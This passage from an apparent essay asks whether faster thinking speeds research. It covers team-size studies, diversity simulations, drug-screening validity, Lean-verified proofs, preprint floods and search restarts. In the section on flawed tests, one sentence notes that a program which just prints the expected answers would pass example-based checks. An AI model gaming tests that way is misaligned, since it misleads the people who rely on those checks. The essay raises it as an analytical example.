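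Some of this effect reflects the kind of science that large teams do, since huge physics experiments need many people. The researchers therefore compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. The researchers suggest that a large team has to keep succeeding to pay its bills and may be more afraid of losing its reputation. A single fast mind could do as much thinking as a large team with fewer salaries to pay.

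In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the result comes mostly from a flaw in the index. Large teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later paper that cites it will also cite something on the list, which lowers the earlier paper's disruption score. Using 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling.

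This test may have favoured the large teams, though. Deleting a reference can make a paper seem to replace earlier work that it built on, and the large teams' papers lost the most references. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores, and they call the exercise a diagnosis rather than a causal test.

They also devised a new index, which scores a paper against one of its references at a time and averages the results. It rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Given a random Nobel Prize-winning paper and a random ordinary paper, the new index ranks the winner higher 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the old one.

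Within weeks, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that celebrated work isn't always disruptive. Their example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, made from sodium atoms. Another team had already made one from rubidium, and the sodium paper extended that discovery with a condensate more than a hundred times larger. The sodium work contributed to a Nobel Prize. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which fits its role in extending an earlier discovery, and +0.61 on the new one.

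This happens because obscure references can't count against a paper under the new index. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 400. Even if everyone who cites the reference also cites the paper, 600 others cite the paper alone, so the score for that reference is (600 − 400)/1,000, or +0.2. A typical reference list has a few famous works and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones raise the average. Huang and Xie also defined a version that gives more weight to well-cited references, which might address this objection, but their main results use equal weights.

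Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references and found that teams were still more likely than solo authors to write strongly developmental papers. This is a fairer test than deleting references, but it covers only strongly developmental papers, and large teams could also write more strongly disruptive ones. An earlier analysis, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), measured average disruption, adjusting for the number of references. Larger teams seemed more disruptive when citations were counted over five years, but less disruptive over periods longer than about ten, because small teams' work takes longer to catch on. The two sides still disagree, since Huang and Xie's adjusted figures favour large teams even over thirty years.

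Whoever is right, these studies measure hits per paper, but a forecaster needs to know hits per unit of effort. Suppose each member of a ten-person team could have written a solo paper in the time the team took to write one. The ten solo papers would produce, on average, nearly seven times as many hits as the team's paper, even though the team's paper is 50 per cent more likely to be a hit than each solo paper. Nobody knows how many solo papers the team members would actually have written.

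Teams seem to do better than lone inventors in patent data. In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming proposed that collaboration makes failures less likely and breakthroughs more likely, because colleagues weed out more of the bad ideas and bring more existing ideas to combine. In the best-of-N model, a team would remove the bottom of the distribution and extend the top. A fast mind has time to criticise its own ideas, but it may miss the same flaw on every reading, and it can combine only what it knows.

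According to *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, earlier research consistently found that lone inventors produced fewer breakthroughs than teams, but it overlooked how far an invention can be broken into parts. Whether a team does better depends on this, much as Grace's first condition would suggest.

### Ten methods or ten people

Grace's exception for variety has a well-known mathematical counterpart. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, ran a simulation with 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver looks for a high value using three different step lengths. A solver with lengths 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when all three checks fail. If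 the step lengths can be anything from 1 to 12 and their order matters, there are 1,320 possible solvers.

When one solver on a team gets stuck, the next starts from that point. The team stops only when it reaches a point where every member is stuck.

The ten best solvers, working as a team, reached an average value of 92.6, while a team of ten chosen at random reached 94.5. When step lengths could go up to 20, the best solvers scored 93.5 and the random team 96.1. Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

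The solvers hardly differed in ability. In one typical run, the best solver working alone scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The values around the circle were also random, so there was no pattern for an expert to learn. People picked at random to work on a real problem would include some who had no idea where to start.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It treats each solver as a function φ, which takes a starting point x to the point where the solver stops, φ(x). The conditions are as follows:

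- A solver never ends up somewhere worse than where it started, and running it again changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- No solver finds the best point from every start.
- At every point except the best one, at least one solver can make progress.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, for some numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, a group of N₁ solvers drawn at random will do better than the best N₁ solvers from a random pool of N.

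*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, attacks the paper and shows how trivial this is. If there are only six solvers, one for each face of a die, a random team chosen by fifty throws will almost certainly include all six. The other team is chosen by throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty. The best solver will come up far more than fifty times, so this team consists of fifty copies of it. Fifty copies get stuck where one does, while a team with all six never gets stuck, so the random team wins. Thompson remarked that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people probably wouldn't do.

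She also found an error in the theorem, which fails if two points can have the same value. An employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the theorem doesn't apply to hiring. It also doesn't explain the simulation, which doesn't generally meet the theorem's conditions.

Thompson reproduced the simulation but doubted that diversity explained the result. When she picked the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. The random teams may have won for a reason other than diversity, or the measure may be flawed. The measure counts two solvers with the same three step lengths in a different order as completely different. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reported a separate replication and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when.

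The simulation is more useful for thinking about speed. A solver that runs a thousand times faster reaches the same point a thousand times sooner and then stays there, because running it again changes nothing. The ten solvers in a team take turns, so a single fast solver that had all ten sets of step lengths could follow the same path and finish in the same place. The team's advantage therefore comes entirely from having ten methods. Real thinkers are less rigid. Someone who is stuck can start again elsewhere or invent a new method, and extra time makes both easier.

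### Teams of AI agents

Developers can now assemble teams from copies of the same language model, which is close to what Thompson thought absurd for job applicants. The copies don't all produce the same ideas, because a model picks its words partly at random. But as the experiments on product ideas showed, their ideas are more alike than people's, and a single system that remembers its earlier ideas can offer more variety than many copies that don't.

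A test of whether a team is better than a single agent needs to give both the same total token budget. If each member of a ten-agent team can use as many tokens as the single agent, the team can do up to ten times as much thinking, and its success may show only that more thinking helps.

A team with the same token budget as a single agent can quickly use up most of it on reading and reports. Suppose a task comes with 30,000 tokens of background material and a budget of a million tokens. A single agent reads the material once and has 970,000 left. Ten agents who all read it have 700,000 left between them. If each then writes a report of 2,000 tokens and reads the other nine, one round of reports uses 200,000 tokens. After three rounds, the team has 100,000 tokens left for the problem. It could save many tokens by giving each agent only part of the material, but only if the task can be divided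 that way.

The experiments with chains of thought made this kind of comparison by giving one long chain the same total number of tokens as several shorter ones, and neither approach was always better. But the shorter chains ran separately, while agents that confer can share partial results. On some problems this saves many steps, as with the workers spread along the path of 1,000 points.

A team of agents can also hold more information at once, since a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Ten agents can each work with a different part of a large program. Running one agent ten times faster wouldn't let it take in more text at once, though it would have time to take notes and reread them.

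### Which limits a fast mind would share

Adding people brings diminishing returns for several reasons, and a fast mind would escape only some of them.

| Cause | How it limits a group | Would it limit one faster mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | People wait for each other, hold meetings and lose details when they explain their work. | Hardly at all while it works alone. It would still have to explain its results to anyone else who needed them. |
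| Duplication | People solve the same problem twice because they don't know about each other's work. | Less than a group, if it remembers what it has tried. Its own ideas would still start to repeat, and sooner in clock time. |
| Limited attention | Nobody can read everything, so new ideas struggle to get noticed. | Not in its own reading, which speeds up too. It would wherever other people had to notice, check or pay for its ideas. |
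| Exhausted easy problems | Each discovery takes more work than the last. | Yes, just as much for a given amount of thinking. It would also use up the remaining easy problems sooner. |
| Narrow variety | People with the same training get stuck in the same places. | Yes, and probably more than a mixed group. It could learn other methods, but it would start with those of one mind. |

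## Telling good ideas from bad ones

A mind that has many methods and doesn't have to wait for colleagues must still choose which ideas to pursue, so having more ideas helps only if it can recognise the good ones. In Girotra and colleagues' experiment, people who began alone had better ideas than the teams did, but lost much of that advantage when they chose which ideas to put forward.

If quality follows a bell curve, a short formula gives the size of the loss. Let R be an idea's true quality and Y the thinker's judgement of it, each in standard deviations above its own average. Suppose the two together follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ, which is the thinker's discernment. Among all the ideas that the thinker scores at y, the average true quality is then ρy. The thinker picks the idea with the highest score, and the highest of N scores is on average as far up its bell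 curve as the best of N ideas is up its own. Therefore

expected quality of the chosen idea = ρ × expected best of N.

| Discernment | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas | 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| 0.77 | 1.93 | 2.50 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

With 100 ideas and a discernment of 0.5, a thinker can expect to choose one that is 1.25 standard deviations above average. To reach 1.93 without judging any better, she needs 10,000 ideas. If she raises her discernment to 0.77, the original 100 are enough. At a discernment of 0.1, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 gains her only about 0.13 of a standard deviation.

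She should also expect the idea she picks to be worse than it looks. At a discernment of 0.5, the winner among 100 ideas looks 2.5 standard deviations above average but turns out to be 1.25 above. The more ideas she chooses from, the larger this gap.

### Using the extra time to judge

A fast thinker can spend some of the extra time judging ideas instead of producing more. Suppose each judgement equals an idea's true quality plus an error. A discernment of 0.5 then means the errors have three times the variance of true quality. If the thinker judges every idea k times, with independent errors, and averages the results, her discernment rises to 1/√(1 + 3/k). This is 0.76 for four judgements and 0.79 for five. Judging 100 ideas four or five times each therefore works about as well as having 10,000 ideas and judging each once.

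Suppose that having an idea and judging it once take equally long, and that a mind which used to have 100 ideas and judge each once now runs 100 times as fast. If it has 10,000 ideas and still judges each once, the idea it chooses improves from 1.25 to 1.93 standard deviations above average. In the same time it could have 1,000 ideas and judge each 19 times, which would raise its choice to 3.0. So a speed-up can improve judgment as well as increase the number of ideas, and a mind that uses it only to have more ideas wastes much of the benefit.

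All this assumes that the errors are independent, but one mind's errors probably aren't. If half of the error variance comes from fixed biases, such as a weakness for elegant theories, rereading can't raise discernment above 0.63. The mind that judged 1,000 ideas 19 times each would then end up at 2.0, hardly better than if it had judged 10,000 ideas once each. To do much better, it would need a different way of judging or outside feedback.

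### Eight hundred times the chemistry

The drug industry spent decades speeding up its search for new drugs, yet its costs rose. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tried to explain why. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. Automated screening, which tests large collections of molecules against a protein involved in a disease, cut the cost of testing tenfold from the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

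Yet the industry's research cost per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. This trend is called Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelt backwards, after the law that describes the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Failures account for most of the cost, and drugs that entered clinical trials in the 2010s were more likely to fail than those that entered in the 1970s.

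Scannell and Bosley's model is close to the formula above. Every candidate molecule has a score Y in some test and a true worth R, which might be its performance in patients. The two follow a two-dimensional bell curve, and their correlation is the test's "predictive validity", or its discernment. A company takes a molecule forward if Y reaches a threshold y_t, and the molecule is a real success if R reaches another threshold, r_t. The result of interest is the share of chosen molecules that succeed:

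P(R ≥ r_t and Y ≥ y_t) / P(Y ≥ y_t).

Higher throughput lets a laboratory set a stricter first threshold. A laboratory that can test 100 molecules for each one it takes forward can accept only the top 1%, which starts 2.32 standard deviations above average. Testing 1,000 would let it accept only the top 0.1%, which starts at 3.09.

Suppose one molecule in 100 could succeed, the laboratory tests 10,000 for each one it takes forward, and its test has a correlation of 0.5. The model then gives a success rate of about 35 per cent. Ten times the throughput raises the rate to 46 per cent, and a hundred times raises it to 57 per cent. If the laboratory instead keeps the same throughput but finds a test with a correlation of 0.6, the rate is 52 per cent. A laboratory whose test fell from a correlation of 0.6 to 0.5 would need about 40 times the throughput to keep the same success rate.

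Across much of the range that Scannell and Bosley tried, a change of 0.1 in the correlation mattered more than a tenfold change in throughput, and it could sometimes offset a hundredfold one. They suspect most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or impossible to know. Throughput hardly matters when the test is very poor. If the correlation is 0.1, testing a hundred times as many molecules raises the success rate in the same example from 2.6 to 3.3 per cent.

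Real drugs pass through several tests in a row, and the errors compound. If A of the starting molecules could win approval and U could not, the ratio of good to bad after three stages is

(A/U) × (TPR₁/FPR₁) × (TPR₂/FPR₂) × (TPR₃/FPR₃),

where TPR is the share of good molecules that a stage lets through and FPR is the share of bad ones. Suppose one molecule in about 10,000 is good and every stage passes 80 per cent of the good ones. If every stage also passes 10 per cent of the bad ones, three stages leave one good molecule for every 20 bad. If every stage passes 20 per cent of the bad ones, they leave one for every 156.

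Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In an example where a tenth of all molecules count as successes, a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the truth finds one success for every 14 molecules screened. Three tests that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and with one another require screening 70 molecules per success, and a larger share of the molecules they pass are failures. Adding a second test can make the choice worse than using the first alone if the second correlates strongly with the first and weakly with the truth. Rereading one's own work is much like using such a second test, because the reader has the same biases as the writer.

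The model assumes that quality and scores follow bell curves, although Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions. It covers only the early stages, where good molecules are rare and few go forward. It also keeps the pool of molecules fixed, so it can't be used to tell whether 800 times the chemistry produced 800 times as many useful candidates.

More seriously, nobody knows the real correlations. Measuring one precisely would require giving patients many molecules, including all those that failed in the laboratory. The model therefore shows that a small fall in discernment could have cancelled an enormous gain in speed, but not whether discernment actually fell.

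Scannell and Bosley give a reason to expect the tests in use to become less predictive. A good test for a disease leads to good drugs, which leave less reason to study that disease, so the test falls out of use. The diseases that remain are the ones with bad tests, and researchers keep using those tests because they have nothing better. Scannell and Bosley also blame a fashion for testing molecules against isolated proteins, because managers can count how many molecules a laboratory tests but can only guess how well the test predicts. Earlier drug researchers often watched what a substance did to patients. That was slow and frequently careless, but a substance's effect on some patients is a very good predictor of its effect on others.

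The usual rival explanation is that the industry had already found the easy drugs, which is the argument economists make about research in general. Scannell and Bosley object that its proponents rarely define what made a drug easy to find, underestimate how hard the old discoveries were, and tend to measure difficulty by the costs they want to explain. But their own account is a version of it, in which the easy drugs were those for diseases with good tests.

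Another explanation is that old drugs set a higher standard for new ones. A company that finds a decent treatment for high blood pressure has to compete with decent ones that are already cheap. Stricter regulators would have a similar effect. In the model, either change raises r_t. In the example with a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 molecules tested for each one chosen, making successes a thousand times rarer cuts the success rate from 35 per cent to 0.4 per cent with no change in the test. We can't tell from the cost figures alone whether the test got worse or the standard got higher.

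Some later evidence suggests that better tests help. Drug approvals increased from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to improved tests for particular cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Results for drugs designed with AI are mixed. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of these drugs passed Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, a much higher rate than usual. About 40 per cent passed Phase II, which first tests whether a drug works in patients with the disease. That is close to the industry's usual rate, though the sample was small. On those figures, AI had improved the choice of molecules more than the choice of biological targets.

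### When the search finds the flaw

The formula for discernment assumes that a better score always means a better idea on average. Many tests have flaws that let a few bad ideas score extremely well. With such a test, a bigger search can make the final choice worse.

In drug screening, some tests detect a reaction by the light it gives off, so a molecule that happens to glow can look like a success. Molecules that clump together or react with nearly everything can also mislead. *Badapple* (Yang, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) describes the time and money that laboratories lose by following such "false trails".

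Suppose a thinker's discernment is 0.5 for ordinary ideas, but one idea in 1,000 has a defect that makes her score it higher than any ordinary idea. Defective ideas are otherwise of average quality. With 100 ideas, there is a 10 per cent chance that at least one is defective, which lowers the expected quality of her choice from 1.25 to 1.13. With 1,000 ideas, the chance is 63 per cent and the expected quality is 0.6. With 10,000, she is almost certain to choose a defective idea, so she does no better than picking at random. She would do best to stop at about 140 ideas. At 50× speed she would pass that point much sooner, and every further idea would lower her expected result.

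This can happen without anyone cheating. The search only has to be wide enough to include defective ideas and to select whatever scores highest. The same problem arises when a model chooses a program because it passes the examples supplied with a programming problem, because a program that just prints the expected answers to those examples will pass too.

Yang and colleagues addressed this problem by looking at each molecule's record in other tests. They used data from about 2,500 tests, run on more than 400,000 compounds under a US National Institutes of Health programme, and grouped the molecules by scaffold, the core structure shared by a family of molecules. Half of the positive results came from 1.4 per cent of the scaffolds. Some of these scaffolds do act on many different proteins, but molecules that do so are usually no more useful as drugs than those that produce a false positive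 by glowing.

Their program gives each scaffold a score, which is the product of three terms multiplied by 100,000. Each term has the form

positives / (number tested + median number tested),

and the three count substances, tests and samples. The median in the denominator stops a scaffold from getting a high score on little evidence. If the median were 50, a scaffold with one positive in one test would get a term of 1/51, or about 0.02, despite its perfect record, and a scaffold with 100 positives in 200 tests would get 0.4. Of the 146,024 scaffolds, 383 scored high enough for a strong warning.

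This works because a molecule that falsely passes a test based on light may well fail a test based on something else. In the 10,000-idea example, a second test without the same defect would reject the ideas that scored well only because of that defect. The thinker would then be back at 1.93, or above it if the second test also gave her information about the remaining ideas. A faster mind can apply a second test quickly, but it first has to suspect that the original test is flawed, and a very high score gives it little reason to do so.

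### When a computer can check the answer

A formal proof is far easier to check than a drug is to test. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Discernment is then almost exactly 1 for whether a proof is valid, so a mind can make any number of bad attempts and lose only time.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long, so nobody could have checked it by reading. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics that people have already written in Lean.)

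The checks were fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the results as they came in on the first day. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and a checker that other programmers wrote independently of Lean's own went through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Even so, a proof checker is a test, and a search this large might find a flaw in it. The communities worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published only nine days earlier. Answering each one rules out a way of being fooled.

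- **Is the statement right?** A proof of something slightly different from the Riemann hypothesis could be perfectly valid. The definition came from Mathlib, where experts had vetted it beforehand. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people built it and got the same exported file.
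- **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with their own proof, which relies on standard set theory, that they can never accept a false one. They worked on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

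Checking an idea with several programs is more reliable than having one thinker reread it several times, because programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share a bug.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a second example from the same month. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis considered polynomials whose variables are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies appreciably, then flipping some single bit must change the value by a substantial amount on average. An ordinary computer can then predict the value by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until no remaining bit has much influence. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer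 needs.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

When Aaronson announced the proof in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he did not yet understand it. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because specialists had read and understood it. In 2019 he had written about other people's attempt to prove the same conjecture, which had no such certificate and turned out to be wrong.

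Neither proof isolates the effect of speed. The models that found them were more capable than earlier ones as well as faster, and PSI's system added methods of its own. Aaronson doesn't know how much that system contributed and how much came from the model. "The third day" is clock time, and nobody can convert it to thinking time without knowing how many copies ran and how fast each one worked. A test of speed alone would run the same model in the same system at a tenth of the pace, once for a month, which ought to give the same proof, and once for only three days. The two proofs do show that in mathematics, judging ideas need not slow a fast search, because the computer confirmed in hours what might have taken referees years.

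Checking a proof establishes whether it is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving or what else the argument might be good for. According to KIberblick, nobody had yet understood the Riemann proof when the communities certified it. On 6 October, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some of the results had Lean certificates and that people had understood almost none of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for as long as he had known her. She described the paper's central construction as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without an AI system's help.

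Mathematicians who hope to use the ideas in an AI system's proofs elsewhere still have to learn them at human speed. A system that could identify the fruitful ideas in its own proofs would depend less on mathematicians, but no certificate would confirm that it had chosen well.

### When people have to judge

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Experiments can settle many questions, but slowly, and researchers first have to decide which ideas are worth testing and which results are worth building on. Papers are beginning to appear faster than researchers can make those judgments.

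arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers post before a journal has reviewed them. Its volunteer moderators look over submissions without refereeing them in full. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the figures. In September 2016 it received 9,869 submissions, and in September 2024 it received 20,569, so the number took eight years to double. It then nearly doubled again in two, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

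From 1 October, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap and explains that, without AI, papers took so long to produce that moderators only needed to restrain the few people who submitted far more than normal.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that the total still rose, to a record 42,152 in October. But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose only from 1,345 to 1,360. The limit may therefore have slowed the growth without reversing it, but one month is too little to tell. The limit also applies only to whoever submits the paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expected members of large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting.

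Avasthi (2026) accepts that the moderators have a hard problem but objects to the policy. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and she argues that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have instead of on how much science people are doing. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory might get from one question to the next in days.

Her objection is partly fair. A limit per person turns away good papers along with bad ones unless authors hold back their weaker work, and the brainstorming experiment suggests that people are not very good at telling which of their own ideas are weaker. But accepting everything would move the choice from the moderators to the readers, who have no more time than before, so it would not get the good papers read.

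A conference has a limited number of places, so it has to choose among submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. The committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. The previous two editions drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. By November, STOC's public list had 1,665. ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference, went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year.

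Doubling the submissions can lower the quality of what a committee picks, even if the new papers are as good as the old. Suppose the reviewers have time for 1,600 readings, each reading has a discernment of 0.5, and the errors are independent. With 800 papers, they can read each one twice, which raises their discernment to 0.63, and the paper they rank first should be 2.0 standard deviations above average. With 1,600 papers, they can read each one only once. The best paper submitted is probably better, but the one they rank first should be only 1.7 standard deviations above average.

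The problem arises when ideas come faster than they can be judged. STOC has tried to narrow the gap by limiting each author to five papers and allowing reviewers to use language models, which could give every paper more readings. Whether those readings help depends on how well the models judge papers, and on whether their errors differ from those of the models that helped to write the papers.

The new rules also require authors to put their names on submissions, post them publicly and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A correct and important proof could be rejected this way if an AI system found it and the authors can't explain it. The committee accepts that risk because it wants speakers who can answer questions. Reviewers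 don't have to watch the videos, and watching one for every paper on the list would take nearly 700 hours at 25 minutes each.

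## Whether faster search means more dead ends

A mind that has ideas faster than anyone can judge them will also pursue many that go nowhere. The worry may be that a faster search reaches more dead ends, that a larger share of its effort goes into them, or that each one takes more effort. A faster search almost always reaches more dead ends, but that matters little by itself. The other two depend mostly on how soon the thinker finds out that something has gone wrong.

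### Ten lines of thought or a hundred

Suppose a chemist can follow ten lines of thought in a week, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a solution, independently of the others. She has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success and can expect about ten dead ends. At ten times the speed, she follows a hundred lines in a week. Her chance of at least one success rises to 87 per cent, and she can expect about 98 dead ends.

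The number of dead ends has gone up tenfold, but their share is 98 per cent at either speed. If she stops at her first success, she will on average meet fewer than half of the 98 dead ends.

At 10×, each dead end takes a tenth as much clock time but the same number of thinking steps. If the chemist is a computer program, each failure therefore uses as much computing as before. If every line ends in a $1,000 laboratory test, a week's failures cost $98,000 instead of $9,800, but the cost per success stays the same. If her budget covers only ten tests a week, the speed-up leaves her chance of success at 18 per cent, unless she uses the extra time to choose better tests.

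The share of lines that fail can change if some are more promising than others, because most people try their most promising ideas first. If the first ten lines each have a 2 per cent chance of success and the other ninety only 0.5 per cent, the fast chemist's chance of at least one success is 48 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if all hundred had a 2 per cent chance, and more than 99 per cent of her lines fail. But a slow chemist who kept going for ten weeks would work through the same poor ideas, so the higher share of failures comes from the amount of searching rather than its speed.

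Failures can also be useful. If exactly one of fifty possible lines works and the chemist never repeats one, each dead end makes the remaining lines more likely to work. Trying ten gives her a 20 per cent chance of success, and trying all fifty guarantees it.

### When the answer comes once a day

So far the chemist has recognised each dead end when she reached it. If she can discover a mistake only through feedback from the outside world, faster thinking can raise the share of her effort that is wasted, because the feedback doesn't arrive any faster.

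Suppose a researcher builds up one long argument, has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and gets a laboratory result every evening. At ordinary speed she takes ten steps a day and has a 60 per cent chance of having made no mistakes when the result arrives. At ten times the speed she takes a hundred steps, and the chance falls to 0.6 per cent.

If she can tell from the result exactly where she first went wrong, she can go back to that point and keep everything before it. At ordinary speed she keeps an average of 7.6 of her ten steps, and at 10× she keeps 18.9 of her hundred. That is more sound steps, but the share wasted rises from 24 to 81 per cent. Further speed would hardly help, because she makes an average of only 19 sound steps before her first mistake. Halving her error rate would raise that average to 39.

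The speed-up can do harm if the result shows only whether the whole argument is right, because one mistake then means throwing out the day's work. Every row of the table except the last is based on this assumption.

| What she does each day | Chance of being on track | Average steps kept per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed, one line of 10 steps | 60% | 6.0 |
| 10×, one line of 100 steps | 0.6% | 0.6 |
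| 10×, stops after 20 steps and waits | 36% | 7.2 |
| 10×, four separate lines of 25 steps, all tested | 73% for at least one | 18.2 |
| 10×, 50 steps, each reread once, catching half the mistakes | 28% | 14.1 |
| 10×, 100 steps, with a test that shows the first mistake | 0.6% | 18.9 |

A fast thinker who keeps going all day gets a tenth as far as a slow one. She could instead stop after ten steps and do exactly as well as her slower self, or after twenty and do slightly better, though she would then be idle for four fifths of the day. To know when to stop, she needs a fair idea of how often she goes wrong.

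Spreading the thinking over several lines works better, if the lines fail independently and the laboratory can run four tests as easily as one.

Rereading takes a fast mind little time, but if it caught no errors, she would keep only 3.8 steps a day. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a widely cited finding that language models don't reliably reason better when they correct themselves without outside information, and sometimes reason worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a test in which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising those made by others. The small model that Zhou and colleagues interrupted with false corrections may have recovered so well because those errors came from outside.

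She could also use the spare time to design a more informative test. In the table, a test that locates the first mistake makes the same hundred steps about thirty times as valuable. Pass-or-fail tests can also locate it if she can apply them partway through the argument. She tests the argument up to step 50, then up to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and so on, finding the first mistake in seven tests. At one test a day that takes a week, but a laboratory that could test every stage at once would find it overnight.

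### When to give up

A thinker who gets no feedback still has to decide how long to keep working on an idea. Computer scientists have studied this question in programs that make random choices as they search. Because of those choices, the same program may solve the same problem in a second on one run and in a week on another.

Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds after a day, and the other nine would each take 100 days. Someone who always persists needs about 90 days on average. Someone who starts again after every unsuccessful day needs only ten on average, despite abandoning nine attempts. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) gives the general rule that restarting can save time if, at some point, the expected remaining time exceeds the expected time for a new attempt. Here, after one unsuccessful day, 99 days remain, while a new attempt would take about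 90 on average.

As *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) recounts, Luby and colleagues proved in 1993 that if the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to give up after the same fixed time on every attempt. If it isn't known, they recommended a sequence of limits that are mostly short but occasionally long: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. This is never far from the best possible strategy, but it can be slower than persisting. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives the example of a task that takes the same time on every attempt. If a proof always takes 100 days, for example, someone who gives up on day 99 of each attempt will never finish it.

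Restarts can make a search much faster. In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998) worked with programs that build a solution one choice at a time and backtrack, undoing a choice, when they reach a contradiction. The researchers had the programs choose at random among options that looked about equally good, and start again after a set number of backtracks. The original program failed to solve one circuit-design problem in more than 24 hours, but with restarts it took 165 seconds on average.

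In a problem about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane, the most efficient limit tested was 16 backtracks per attempt. The program abandoned more than 99 per cent of its attempts at that limit, but needed an average of only 1,861 backtracks in total to find a solution. With a limit of 128,000, about a third of attempts succeeded, but the average total rose to 307,550. With a limit of two, no attempt succeeded. Attempts abandoned at the limit weren't strictly dead ends, because the program would eventually have found a solution if it had continued, but a thinker in the middle of an attempt often can't tell whether it will fail or just take a very long time.

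The gains come from heavy tails, where a few attempts take far longer than the rest. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) reports 10,000 runs of a program on one school timetable. The program found a solution within 1,000 backtracks in 80 per cent of runs, but 5 per cent still had none after a million. If the runs are independent, restarting once after 1,000 backtracks and stopping after another 1,000 leaves only 4 per cent unsolved. With time for 2,000 backtracks, one restart would therefore solve this problem more often than a 500-fold increase in speed without restarting.

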